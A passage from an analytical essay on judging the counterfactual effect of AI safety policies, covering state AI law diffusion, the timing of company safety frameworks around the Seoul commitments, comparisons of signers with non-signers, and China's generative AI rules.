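Close votes aren't representative of all votes, and popular policies are more likely to pass eventually. In Freitas-Groff's simulations, the effect of passing was about a quarter smaller after 100 years for proposals with more than 55% support. Defeat can also be fairly brief at the local level. American towns that narrowly rejected a land conservation measure later passed about 0.28 more such measures, on average, than towns that had narrowly approved one. Where a policy is easy to strengthen or weaken through negotiation,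 as in Congress, failed proposals often pass later in a weaker form, which is roughly what happened in California.

These results are some guide to AI laws but a poor one to what companies do voluntarily. A company can drop or rewrite a policy without asking voters or a legislature, and Constantin reported that OpenAI was rewriting its safety rules within weeks of the July breakout. Freitas-Groff guesses, with a lot of uncertainty, that company policies don't last as long as laws. Policies also persisted less when public interest could be expected to grow after the vote, and interest in AI has grown quickly. A framework written for the models of 2025 may be obsolete long before anyone repeals it, so it makes little sense to use a horizon of a century. The findings about proposals that lost their votes may carry over better to AI. If only one group is pushing for a dull safeguard, such as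 a particular rule on record-keeping, and that group gives up, the safeguard might not come up again for years.

### When the speed-ups add up to too much

When two actors were both needed, adding their separate effects counts the total twice, including when the effect is time gained. In Malawi, regulation needed both LEEP's study and the standards bureau's cooperation. If losing either would have delayed regulation by eight years, each made it arrive eight years earlier, but adding the two effects would wrongly give sixteen years.

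Claims of credit can also add up to more than the actors' combined effect when neither actor is necessary. Suppose a safeguard has a background hazard of 0.25 a year, so the expected wait is four years, and each of two campaigns adds another 0.25. One campaign reduces the wait to two years, and both together reduce it to 1.33, so their combined gain is 2.67 years. If we measure each campaign alone against a world with neither, each gets credit for two years, for a total of four.

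The but-for test understates the gain, as it does with other redundant causes. Removing one campaign while the other continues lengthens the wait by only 0.67 years, so the two effects add up to half of the 2.67 years gained by both together. Counting the campaigns one after the other makes the gains add up to 2.67 years, but it credits two years to whichever is counted first and 0.67 to the second, even though both did the same thing. A funder reading both campaigns' reports therefore needs to know what each assumed about the other, and can check the claims by estimating how long the wait would have been without either.

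## What does the order and timing of adoption show?

An estimate of how much earlier one safeguard arrived because of an actor relies on one known date and a guess at when the safeguard would otherwise have arrived. When dozens of states or companies adopt similar safeguards, there are many dates to compare, and their order may show who influenced whom. But the first adopter may have influenced the others or may only have reacted faster to something they all saw. Political scientists who study how laws spread between American states use event-history models to distinguish these two explanations, with mixed success.

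### From dates to a model

An event-history model uses a table with one row for each case in each period, such as one state in one year. Each row records whether the state adopted the policy that year, facts about the state, and which other states had already adopted it. A state that first adopts in 2020 has a 0 for each earlier year, a 1 for 2020, and no rows after that. A state that never adopts has a row for every year, so it also provides evidence.

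The model predicts p, the hazard in yearly steps. Researchers often use a logit, which works with the odds, p / (1 − p):

log odds of adoption = a + b × (a neighbor has adopted) + c × (the state's traits) + d × (year)

A neighbor's adoption makes no difference if b is zero and roughly doubles the odds of adoption if b is 0.7, because exp(0.7) is about 2. The model includes states' traits because neighboring states often resemble each other. Two rich, Democratic states on the same coast may pass the same law in quick succession without either influencing the other.

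### How policies spread

*A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers* (2026) studies the public lists that governments keep of their AI systems. It names learning, competition, coercion and shared norms as ways a policy can spread. Shared norms lead organizations to imitate their peers. Each mechanism should produce a somewhat different pattern of adoption dates, and so should a common shock, though a shock isn't a way of spreading.

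| Mechanism | Why others adopt | Timing to expect |
|---|---|---|
| Learning | They see that the policy worked elsewhere | A gap while early results come in, then faster adoption if they are good |
| Competition | A rival's move changes what pays | Close rivals respond first |
| Imitation | Peers treat the policy as normal | Adoption speeds up as adopters accumulate, even before there are results |
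| Coercion | Someone with power demands it | A cluster around a deadline, among those under pressure |
| Common shock | The same event affects everyone | Everyone becomes likelier to adopt at once, whoever has already done so |

In practice the patterns overlap. The same study describes "transfer agents", such as consultants and civil-society groups, who carry an idea from one adopter to another. Two organizations that got an idea from the same consultant can look as if one copied the other.

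### The first state AI laws

Parinandi, Crosson and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the politics and content of US State artificial intelligence legislation*, applied an event-history model to early state AI laws. States enacted 27 of the 181 AI bills that the National Conference of State Legislatures listed for 2018 to 2022. The main model covers 266 state-years and predicts when each state passed its first AI law.

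The coefficient for having a neighbor with an AI law was 0.86, with a standard error of 0.94. Taken at face value, having such a neighbor multiplies the odds of adoption by about 2.4, which would raise a 5% chance to 11%. But the 95% confidence interval runs from about −1.0 to 2.7, so that 5% chance could become anything from 2% to 44%. The estimate is not statistically significant, but it is also far too imprecise to show that neighbors don't matter.

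When Parinandi and colleagues let states adopt more than one law in their model, the neighbor coefficient fell to −0.20, and when they predicted the introduction of bills instead of their passage, it was 0.14. Neither was significant, nor was the influence between ideologically similar states. States with higher unemployment were less likely to adopt, and there was weaker evidence that states with larger economies and those under full Democratic control were more likely to. In a separate analysis of legislators' votes, Democrats and liberals were more likely to support bills that protected consumers.

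The time trend was much stronger. Its coefficient of 2.94 (standard error 0.60) means that the odds of adoption rose almost nineteenfold with each year, other things equal. Each new law may have encouraged the next, but a common shock can also produce a trend like this. If news about AI made every legislature in the country more willing to act, adoption would rise everywhere without any influence from earlier adopters.

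The estimated trend also depends on holding other things equal, including the national inflation rate, which is the same for every state in a given year. The coefficient on inflation is −2.51, so a rise of 1.2 percentage points cancels a whole year of the trend. Together, the two variables fit a national curve through about six years, too few to show whether inflation, the passage of time or something else produced the curve.

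One remedy is to give each year its own constant in the equation. This removes anything that affected all states equally that year and leaves a comparison between states that had an adopting neighbor and states that didn't. But it also removes the influence of any adopter that everyone was watching. If every legislature reads about California's law in the same week, that year's constant includes California's influence along with that of the economy. The same would be true of Anthropic's safety policy, which every other developer could read as soon as it came out.

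There are other reasons not to rely on these results. The main model fits fifteen predictors to at most 27 first adoptions. It also counts any law about AI as an adoption, including laws creating committees to promote innovation as well as a ban on discriminatory algorithms in insurance. The field has since changed too. Goodwin's *Congress, State Lawmakers Racing to Keep Up With AI* (2026), a law firm article, counts 150 AI-related state laws in 2025 and more than 1,500 bills under consideration in 2026.

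Denford, Dawson and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing the passage of state-level AI bills*, tried to explain the outcomes of 386 bills by each state's income, poverty, workforce, business environment and politics. They had no measure of what other states had already done, so their analysis can't show whether states influenced one another, and adding more bills wouldn't change that.

### Copied text

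When dates can't show whether two laws arose independently, their wording can help. Two legislatures that react separately to the same news may both pass a law that year, but they are unlikely to write the same long sentence.

For most AI bills, there is little evidence of copying between states. Kim's 2025 dissertation, *Artificial Intelligence Policy under Uncertainty*, compared the text of more than 600 state bills from 2017 to 2025. Much of the similarity was between bills from the same state, where legislators had reintroduced an old bill or filed duplicates in one session. Kim found some shared language between states, but only limited reuse of another state's text from an earlier session, as would be expected if states were borrowing from an early adopter. *Patterns of Textual Similarity in U.S. State AI Legislation*, a conference paper from April 2026, reported that copying between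 states was rare and mostly confined to definitions. It covers the same years and a similar number of bills, so it may not be independent evidence.

Pham, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues (2026), in *Using AI to Make Sense of AI Policy*, looked for a different kind of copying, from model bills that outside groups write for legislators. They searched 1,804 state and federal bills for language from two model bills, one associated with the software company Workday and one from the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law. A few bills each year resembled the Lawyers' Committee's text, and one bill in Congress was very similar to it. Bills resembling Workday's were much rarer in 2025 than in 2024, though the 2025 data stop in mid-April.

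Model texts also mean that shared wording doesn't show who led. *U.S. State Guidance on AI in K-12 Education* (2026) counts exact phrases of five, eight and ten words that appear in more than one state's advice to schools. In one example, the guidance from West Virginia and Utah shares language with a template from the organization TeachAI. Someone who compared only the two states might conclude that one had copied the other, when both could have used the template. The study therefore reports its counts without assigning a direction of influence.

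Laws on the most advanced models look more like real borrowing. A Massachusetts bill reproduces the text California adopted, while most similar bills elsewhere add provisions of their own, according to *Five trends in the new state AI legislative session*, an article from IAPP, a privacy professionals' association. Illinois's law follows the transparency rules in California and New York but adds compulsory outside audits from 2028, according to Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026). California and New York had each considered compulsory outside checks and dropped them, as CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* recounts, so Illinois did not simply copy their laws.

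Even if one state copies another's law word for word, it might have passed a similar law anyway. Legislators who had already decided to regulate AI would naturally start from a text that another state had passed. California's law may have saved Illinois little more than drafting time, or it may have shown that such a law could survive industry opposition. Governments can also borrow from companies. CSIS, a Washington think tank, found that the frontier AI bills that became law were the modest ones that mirrored what companies already did. Companies had been publishing safety frameworks for two years before California required them.

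### Twelve safety policies in order

The dates below cover the twelve companies that had published a policy by December 2025, and they come from several records. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives the exact date of its first version in a changelog. Wildeford, writing from the Paris summit in February 2025, reported in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety* that five companies launched frameworks around the same time. The references in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) date Naver's policy to 2024.

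| Company | First published |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | 19 September 2023 |
| OpenAI | December 2023 |
| Google DeepMind | 17 May 2024 |
| *Seoul summit opens* | *21 May 2024* |
| Naver | Later in 2024 |
| Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft, xAI (as a draft) | February 2025 |
| Magic, Nvidia | By March 2025 |

Three of the twelve frameworks came before Seoul. At least six came in February 2025, the month of the Paris summit, which companies had accepted in Seoul as their deadline. The dates for Magic and Nvidia are less precise, but at least one of the two probably belongs with the February group, because the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) dated more than half of the frameworks to 2025, and METR had listed all twelve by that March.

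Magic and Nvidia also joined after the original sixteen signatories, as did 01.AI and Minimax. The British government last updated its list of signatories on 7 February 2025, three days before the deadline. A company that already has a framework, or is about to publish one, gives up little by signing. These late signatories may therefore have signed because they had or were planning a framework, rather than adopting one because they had signed.

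Looking at the original signatories is safer. Thirteen of them had no framework when the summit opened, and their publication dates can go into a very small event-history table. As before, IBM and Samsung count as not having published.

| Period | Without a framework at the start | Published one |
|---|---|---|
| Late May to December 2024 | 13 | 1 |
| January to March 2025 | 12 | 6 |
| April to December 2025 | 6 | 0 |

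The earlier estimate of 2.7 months gained per company assumed a constant hazard of about 0.49 a year. But if twelve companies had acted independently at that rate, the chance of six or more publishing in those three months would be about one in 900, so the estimate is only a rough guide.

### What the cluster supports

The governments and companies had set the deadline nine months in advance, and it is hard to think of another reason why Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft and xAI would all publish within a few weeks of it. The promise, and the summit where people would ask about it, very probably affected when they published. The promise was voluntary, so "coercion" is too strong a word, but the timing is what we would expect from pressure with a deadline.

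It is much less clear that these companies would otherwise have had no framework. Tax returns and conference papers both cluster around deadlines, but hardly anyone would write a tax return without being told to, while most of the research behind the papers would have gone ahead anyway. Microsoft's framework would carry the same February date whether the promise created it or only brought it forward by a few months.

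The promise may even have delayed some frameworks. A company whose framework was ready in November 2024 had good reason to wait until the Paris summit, when publishing it would get more attention.

No new company joined METR's list between March and December 2025, after the deadline, but this lull doesn't show whether the promise created the six frameworks or only brought them forward. If they were due soon anyway, publishing them early should leave a lull afterwards. There should also be a lull if the promise created all six, because the remaining signatories would then have had little reason of their own to publish. The lull also covers only six remaining original signatories.

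The deadline also led more companies to publish a policy than to do everything governments had asked for. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, found on 19 February that ten of the sixteen original signatories had not publicly met every part of the commitment. It gave six of them an F, and the best grade was a B−. According to the text AGORA reproduces, every signatory had promised in Seoul not to develop or deploy a model at all if it couldn't keep the risks below its own thresholds. Yet in March 2025 METR found conditions for halting development in only seven of the twelve policies, and conditions for halting deployment in eight.

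### Rival explanations

Stronger models are one alternative explanation. METR recounts that OpenAI had judged that its o1-preview model could help experts plan to reproduce known biological threats, and that its deep research system, before safeguards, was close to giving novices meaningful help. Results like these could have persuaded several companies at once that they needed a policy. That explains well why companies were willing to sign and publish, but not why they published when they did, because companies whose models differed widely in ability published together, and Cohere's framework was mostly about risks to its business customers, such as malware and discriminatory outputs.

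Draft European rules are a stronger alternative explanation, because the EU was writing its Code of Practice during the same winter. Companies could have started work on frameworks because they expected to need them, then found Paris a convenient occasion to release them. But no company joined METR's list when the EU's obligations for general-purpose models began in August 2025, and the French developer Mistral still hadn't published a framework by December. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes, however, that the code requires companies to supply their frameworks to the EU's AI Office, so a company could have written one for regulators without showing it to anyone else.

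The third possibility is that the others were following Anthropic. In a post on the third version of its policy, Anthropic (2026) claims that the policy encouraged other companies to adopt similar standards, and notes that OpenAI and Google DeepMind did so "within a few months". OpenAI took about three months and Google DeepMind about eight. Williams and Freund also write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the Centre for the Governance of AI, that many companies modeled their frameworks on Anthropic's.

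Other companies seem likely to have copied Anthropic's policy, at least its format. But METR was promoting the same idea to the industry and could have been the source for several companies, much as TeachAI was for the two states. The Seoul text called for thresholds, safeguards tied to them and conditions for stopping, so the later frameworks would have looked alike even if the companies had never read Anthropic's. The date of Google DeepMind's framework is equally consistent with imitating Anthropic and preparing for Seoul. Imitation alone also doesn't explain why six companies waited about seventeen months after Anthropic's policy and then adopted theirs at about the same time.

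These explanations can all be partly true. Anthropic and METR may have supplied the idea, stronger models and European drafts may have provided a reason to adopt it, and the Seoul promise may have set a date for doing so.

Six signatories, including Mistral and Zhipu AI, never published a policy. They could read Anthropic's policy, knew how fast models were improving and had made the same promise as the rest, so those things together weren't enough to make a company publish. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) points out that the group includes all three Chinese signatories, though most of the companies that broke the promise were not Chinese. (The study counts eight such companies out of twenty, because it includes IBM and Samsung.) Some companies could ignore the promise for most of a year without much consequence, so it probably had its effect on companies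 that already had another reason to publish. If so, that is a further reason to think the promise mainly affected when companies published.

### When adopters retreat

A standard event-history model leaves out everything that happens after adoption. Anthropic would drop out of the data in September 2023, when it adopted its policy, and no later change to that policy would affect the result. This is a serious gap when the model is used to study voluntary safeguards.

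*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found that several commitments had weakened over time without a clear justification. xAI's draft from February 2025 set specific capability thresholds. xAI then released Grok 4, which exceeded those thresholds in cyberattack tests, and in August it replaced the draft with a version that had no such thresholds. A table of adoption dates would show that xAI met the deadline, but not that it later removed the thresholds.

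Anthropic's retreat was more public. Its earlier policy had said that it would not train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless it had safeguards to keep the risk acceptable, which implied that it would pause if it lacked them. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped this commitment. Some of the stricter measures, including protection against theft of its models by the most capable states, became recommendations for the whole industry that Anthropic doesn't promise to follow alone. The company gave three reasons: tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a threshold, the political climate had turned against regulation, and the strictest measures were very difficult for one company to meet alone. An executive also argued that unilateral commitments made no sense if competitors were "blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety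 restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic kept all its existing protections. It also promised to publish regular reports on the overall risk from its models and to try to match any rival's more effective safeguards if the cost was similar. Williams and Freund first reacted negatively to the change, but they came to think it better for a company to admit its limits than to maintain a promise it wouldn't keep.

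Anthropic's retreat from its commitment to pause is harder to date than its adoption of it. The original policy allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency. The second version, from October 2024, said that Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent ones, so the commitment was conditional on competitors for sixteen months before Anthropic dropped it. Anthropic can therefore be credited with about thirteen months of a nearly unconditional commitment, or twenty-nine months if the conditional period is included.

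A better model would treat each commitment separately and give its adoption and withdrawal their own hazard rates. It could then test whether withdrawals spread as adoptions seem to. Williams and Freund worry that other companies will use Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken their own policies without adding anything in return. If several do so over the next year, Anthropic will again appear to have led. But every developer faces the competition that Anthropic gave as its reason for the change, so some of them might have done the same even if Anthropic had kept its promise.

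## What can comparing companies show?

Publication dates couldn't show whether companies wrote safety frameworks because of the Seoul promise or would have written them later anyway, partly because every company that published one had also made the promise. Comparing companies that made a promise with companies that didn't should reveal more about what the promise achieved.

John Stuart Mill set out the logic of such comparisons in *A System of Logic* (1843). His method of agreement is to look for something shared by all the cases in which the outcome occurred. All twelve companies with a framework by December 2025 had signed the Seoul commitments, but all twelve also developed AI models and could read Anthropic's policy, so the method can't single out signing as the cause. It also leaves out companies such as Mistral, which signed but didn't publish a framework, and it finds no cause if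 one company acted because of its customers and another because of a coming law.

Mill's method of difference compares a case in which the outcome occurred with one in which it didn't, where the two are alike in every respect but one. That difference must then be the cause, or part of it. No two companies are that alike, so political scientists settle for a "most similar cases" design, choosing cases that differ in the suspected cause but match on whatever else is likely to affect the outcome. Microsoft and Apple, for example, are both huge American technology companies, but they differed in what they were selling when Microsoft signed the White House commitments. Apple signed a year later, only after unveiling Apple Intelligence, its set of generative AI features, and for most of that year it had few products to which the promised safeguards could apply.

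### What makes a comparison fair

Even similar companies may start from different levels, so researchers need to measure each one before and after the promise. They can then calculate

effect of signing = (signers' score after − before) − (non-signers' score after − before)

This works if, without signing, the signers would have changed by as much as the non-signers did. That is doubtful if they signed because they were already planning to do more. Ideally, whether a company signed would have nothing to do with how hard it was already working on safety.

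von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, explains the problem with a badly designed drug trial. If doctors let people choose whether to take a drug, the sick will take it and the healthy won't, and comparing the two groups' health afterwards says little about the drug. Real trials avoid this by assigning patients at random. Nobody drew lots to decide which AI companies would sign.

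### Scoring the White House commitments

Wang and colleagues have made the most thorough comparison of the companies that signed the White House commitments. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company's rewards for reporting security flaws cover its AI systems. Two researchers independently scored each of the sixteen companies on every indicator, based on what the company had published. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

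OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, and Apple came last with 13%, against the average of 53%. The 17% average for protecting model weights was the lowest of the eight commitments. (The detailed score table gives 23%, because it credits Palantir with full marks where the text gives it zero.) Companies that signed earlier scored higher:

| Signed | Companies | Months from signing to the end of 2024 | Average score |
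|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | 7 | 17 | 69% |
| September 2023 | 8 | 15 | 45% |
| July 2024 | 1 (Apple) | 5 | 13% |

The July group scored 24 points higher than the September group, a gap that two extra months under the promise can hardly explain. Wang and colleagues suggest instead that the July group's business practices already fitted the commitments better.

The scores also differed by membership of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of advanced models. Its six members took the top six places and averaged 74%, against 41% for the other companies. All six had signed in July 2023. The only other July signer, Inflection, scored 37%, below the September group's average, though its score is weaker evidence because Microsoft hired most of its staff in March 2024. The early signers' higher scores may therefore reflect a difference between leading developers and other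 companies rather than a benefit of signing early.

Comparing Forum members only with each other wouldn't necessarily fix this. Signers committed to "establish or join" a forum for sharing safety practices, and four of them founded the Frontier Model Forum that same month. If the commitment led them to found it, a comparison among members would leave out part of the commitment's effect.

The bigger problem is that the study has no scores for companies that never signed, or for the signers before they signed. Suppose the July group rose from 55% at signing to the 69% in the study, while similar companies that never signed rose from 30% to 40% over the same period (the 55%, 30% and 40% are invented). The signers would finish 29 points ahead, but they would have improved by 14 points and the others by 10, so signing would account for only four points. With a different starting score for the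 signers, the estimated effect could be large or zero.

The scores depend on disclosure, so a company could also gain points just by writing up what it had always done. Some points required no effort. The average for watermarking and tracing AI-generated content was 92%, largely because companies that made no audio or image models received full marks. Every company got the point for reporting what its models could do, which Wang and colleagues attribute to market forces.

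Wang and colleagues set out to measure whether companies kept their word, and none of this is a flaw in a study of that question. The six-month reports they recommend would help show what signing changed.

### Do promises constrain or screen?

Companies that sign a safety promise might behave better than companies that don't for either of two reasons. The promise may constrain them, because breaking it would damage their reputation. Or it may screen them, because only companies that already meant to behave well are willing to sign. In the screening case, outsiders can use the list of signatories to tell which companies to trust, but the companies would have acted the same way without the promise.

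Scholars of international law have argued about this for decades. Some had found that governments mostly keep their treaties, with little need for enforcement. *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) responds that governments choose which treaties to sign, so a high rate of compliance may mean that they sign undemanding ones. The paper imagines a school board member who goes to concerts in two districts, one of which has cut its orchestras' rehearsals by three-quarters. She hears equally few mistakes in both and concludes that rehearsals don't matter, but the orchestras with less time to rehearse may have switched to easier music.

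Downs and colleagues therefore want to know a treaty's "depth", meaning how far it requires governments to depart from what they would have done without it. They suggest estimating that baseline from the situation at signing or from the trend before it, and admit that both are crude. Deeper treaties need more enforcement. In their model of two countries cutting tariffs, the threat of a two-period punishment can sustain a 5% cut, but even the threat of permanent retaliation can't sustain one above about 37%.

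By this standard, a promise to report a model's capabilities is shallow. The promise to reward outsiders who report flaws required more of many companies, and eight of the sixteen scored zero on it. Secrecy could plausibly explain a low score on protecting model weights, but not a zero on this promise, because a reward scheme works only if people know about it. So the promise probably didn't constrain about half of the signers at all.

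### Which countries signed the IMF's promise?

von Stein tested the two explanations on a promise that many countries have made. Under Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's founding treaty, they agree not to restrict payments for ordinary foreign transactions, such as imports. Beth Simmons, a political scientist, had found that signing made a country up to 27 percentage points less likely to impose restrictions, after allowing for differences in its economic circumstances.

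The data cover up to 133 countries from 1967 to 1997. Among countries that eventually signed, the share with restrictions fell from 70% to 31% in roughly the four years before signing. In those years they already behaved much like countries that had signed. The IMF usually pressed members to remove their restrictions before urging them to sign.

A government committed to open markets could be both more likely to sign and less likely to impose restrictions, but economic statistics can't measure that commitment. Von Stein therefore estimated three equations together: one for whether a country signs, one for what signers do, and one for what non-signers do. This method allows unmeasured influences on signing to be correlated with unmeasured influences on behavior, and among signers the correlation was strong. With that correlation taken into account, signing lowered the chance of restrictions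 by 13 percentage points in the first year after a country had lifted them, and by almost nothing after that. Selection accounted for 31% to 95% of the effect found by the simpler method, depending on how long ago the country had last imposed restrictions.

Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, replied that a treaty can both screen and constrain. If breaking a promise has serious consequences, governments that expect to break it will stay away, so a promise that constrains should also screen. They also argued that good behavior before signing may be an effect of the treaty, because a government that plans to sign has reason to make sure it can comply. Von Stein doubts that the treaty explains this earlier behavior, partly because countries were more likely to impose restrictions in the years after signing than in the year they signed, which is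 odd for a government trying to build a reputation.

The statistical objections are harder to dismiss. One variable in the model predicted signing almost perfectly, which makes this kind of estimate unreliable. Simmons and Hopkins also reran the model with and without the correction for selection, changing nothing else, and found that the correction lowered the first-year effect only from 13.7 points to 9.8. Much of the remaining disagreement came from how each side accounted for time. When Simmons and Hopkins instead matched signers with similar non-signers, they got effects close to Simmons's original estimate. But matching can use only what researchers have measured, so it can't rule out the hidden commitment to open markets that worried von Stein.

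One round of scores for sixteen companies won't settle the question for AI, given that experts disagree this much even with three decades of data on over a hundred countries.

### When the worst polluters join

Responsible Care, an American chemical industry program, resembles the White House commitments more closely. The industry's trade association created it in 1989, after a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and public opinion turned against chemical companies. Members had to adopt codes containing more than 100 management practices, but they set their own targets and assessed their own progress. The association had never expelled a member for failing to follow the codes.

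In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, King and Lenox had data on non-members and on the years before the program, both of which Wang and colleagues lacked. Since 1987, federal rules had required chemical plants above a certain size to report their toxic emissions, whether or not they belonged to the association. King and Lenox followed 3,606 facilities owned by about 1,500 firms until 1996, weighted each chemical by its toxicity, and compared each facility's emissions with the level predicted from its size and line of business.

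Firms that polluted more than others in their line of business were more likely to be members. They may have wanted the program's help, or its protection from critics. Members then improved more slowly than non-members. The difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox allowed for fixed differences between firms. That method estimates the program's effect only from firms that joined or left during the period. The safest conclusion is that the study found no sign of a benefit, not that the program made members worse.

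The industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the decade, and they fell faster after 1990. Someone who looked only at members would probably have credited Responsible Care with the progress. King and Lenox do raise the possibility that the program helped by turning critics' attention to non-members, who then cleaned up faster. In that case, comparing the two groups would understate what the program achieved.

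Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, looked for factors that affected whether a plant's owner joined Responsible Care but were unrelated to the plant's own pollution. In one analysis they used the characteristics of the owner's other plants. In another they used whether the owner had belonged to the trade association before the program existed, since existing members had to adopt it to stay in. Across 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001, they estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%, while plants overall were cutting theirs by about 4% a year. The other plants' characteristics may not be as unrelated to the plant's pollution as the method requires, because a badly run firm may run all its plants badly.

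The IMF's promise attracted countries that were already behaving well, but the chemical industry's attracted firms that were behaving badly, so we can't assume that selection makes AI promises look better than they are. The high scores of the July 2023 group suggest that the White House attracted willing companies first, but a developer with a poor record could also gain from appearing on the same list as Anthropic and OpenAI.

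### A better study of AI companies

A better study would first add companies that didn't sign. Seven of the sixteen original Seoul signatories are not on the White House list: G42, Mistral, Naver, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu AI. The study would then use archived web pages and technical reports to date each practice at each company, starting in 2022, and would leave out practices that don't apply to a company's products.

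If we know when each company adopted a practice, the three signing dates can help separate the effect of the promise from that of a common shock. A common shock should have sped up all the companies at the same time, whereas the promise should have sped up each group around its own signing date. An improvement shortly before signing would be harder to interpret, because the companies could have been preparing to sign, or the promise could have attracted companies that were already improving.

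The gap between July and September 2023 is too short to help much, and the September signers may have started work as soon as they saw the first announcement. The ten months from September 2023 to July 2024 are more promising, but Apple is the only later signer to compare with the other fifteen. The wording also changed, from covering only models more powerful than GPT-4 and everything else available in July 2023 to covering models more powerful than the company's own best in September. A company with modest models could therefore release a better one without triggering the July promise, but the same release would trigger the September one.

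Researchers could also compare practices within each company. The commitments covered reporting on a model's capabilities and limitations, but not on its training data or the computing power used to build it. A company that became more open about everything after July 2023 probably didn't do so mainly because of the promise. The promise is a much better explanation if the company became more open only about what it had promised to report. This comparison allows for a company's size, wealth and general attitude to openness, because these are the same for both kinds of information.

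The small number of companies would still limit what anyone could detect. Scores vary so much within the July and September groups that their averages would have to differ by about 15 points, or four to five of the 30 indicators, for the gap to be distinguishable from chance. Changes over time might vary less than the scores do, which is another reason to collect a baseline. Of the seven Seoul signers that could serve as a comparison group, only xAI is American, so most of the comparison would be between companies that answer to different governments.

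## What can comparing countries show?

Comparing companies under different governments is useful for studying what governments achieve, though it is poorly suited to studying promises. Chinese and American companies build similar chatbots, but since August 2023 only the Chinese companies have had to put theirs through a security assessment and file with a regulator before offering them to the public.

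### Two inferences

If a safeguard appears in a country without a certain law, the law was not necessary for the safeguard in that country. OpenAI trained ChatGPT to decline some requests in 2022, when no American law required it, so refusal training in the United States didn't depend on a law. The same reasoning applies to a campaign or a summit. It fails if the company was preparing for a law it expected or following one made elsewhere, as can happen when European rules spread abroad. It also fails if the two countries' safeguards share a name but do very different things. For example, training a chatbot not to discuss a past massacre protects different people from training it not to help plan a new one.

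Even a sound inference of this kind doesn't apply to the country that has the law. Suppose American companies train their models to refuse because they fear losing business customers, while Chinese companies don't have that fear and do it only because the state makes them. Models would then refuse in both countries, but only China would need the law, and it would be wrong to conclude from the American refusals that the Chinese law is unnecessary.

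If a safeguard appears only where the law exists, the law gains some credit. But countries with different laws also differ in language, customers and politics, and officials sometimes write down what local companies were already doing. The inference is safer when the safeguard follows the law in detail, covering what the law covers and stopping where it stops, because a general difference between two countries is unlikely to stop at the same place. We can therefore compare two types of request in both countries:

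effect of the law ≈ (refusals of covered requests − refusals of other requests, in China) − (the same difference in the United States)

The subtraction removes any general caution among Chinese developers and any tendency of developers everywhere to worry more about one type of request. It can't remove factors that affect only Chinese developers' handling of the covered topics, such as training text from which censors had already deleted those topics.

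### What Chinese rules require

China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* took effect on 15 August 2023. One article requires providers to uphold "Core Socialist Values" and bans content that incites subversion, harms the nation's image or undermines national unity, as well as content that promotes terrorism, ethnic hatred, violence or obscenity. A provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating it, correct the model through further training and report the matter, which comes close to legally requiring refusal training. The rules cover only services for the public in mainland China, so a company that develops a model without offering it there is exempt.

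Services that could shape public opinion or mobilize people must also undergo a security assessment and file their algorithms. Pan and Xu write in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* that companies file with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, before release, and that 238 services completed the process in 2024. The regulator also checks companies afterwards. After a campaign from April to July 2025, it reported that companies such as 360 had become more accurate at blocking politically sensitive and pornographic content.

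*Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), published by TC260, a national standards committee for cybersecurity, made the assessment quantitative. It lists 31 risks, of which eight are violations of core socialist values and nine are kinds of discrimination. The rest are commercial violations, violations of other people's rights, and inaccurate or useless answers in sensitive services such as medical advice. Each provider builds its own banks of test questions.

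| Test | Question bank | Questions sampled | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety of answers | At least 2,000, covering all 31 risks | At least 1,000 | At least 90% of answers contain none of the risks |
| Questions to refuse | At least 500, covering the 17 political and discrimination risks | At least 300 | Model refuses at least 95% |
| Questions to answer | At least 500, including some on China's political system and history | At least 300 | Model refuses at most 5% |

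The bank sizes are recommendations, but the pass marks are requirements. A provider may run the assessment itself, in which case senior managers sign the report. Under the last row, a company can't pass by having its model decline every question about Chinese politics, so it must also train the model to give acceptable answers. In a study that counts refusals, a low rate could therefore mean that the state has little influence on a model, or that it has influenced the answers instead.

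On 1 November 2025, the national standard GB/T 45654-2025 replaced much of this (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, *Cybersecurity Technology*, 2025). It keeps the question banks and all the pass marks, but moves the 95% and 5% marks to an appendix of reference methods, leaving only the 90% mark in the main text. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which published the English translation, wrote that it was unclear how far the authorities could enforce the stricter measures given the fierce competition between Chinese companies.

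Companies that must pass these tests helped write them. Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Baichuan and Zhipu AI helped draft the 2024 document, and DeepSeek helped draft the 2025 standard. *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (Chun, Schroeder de Witt and Elkins, 2024) describes Chinese AI rules as emerging from repeated exchanges among officials, academics, companies and think tanks. Some requirements may therefore describe what companies already did, so the existence of a standard can't show that the state caused the practice.

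### Refusing to discuss Chinese politics

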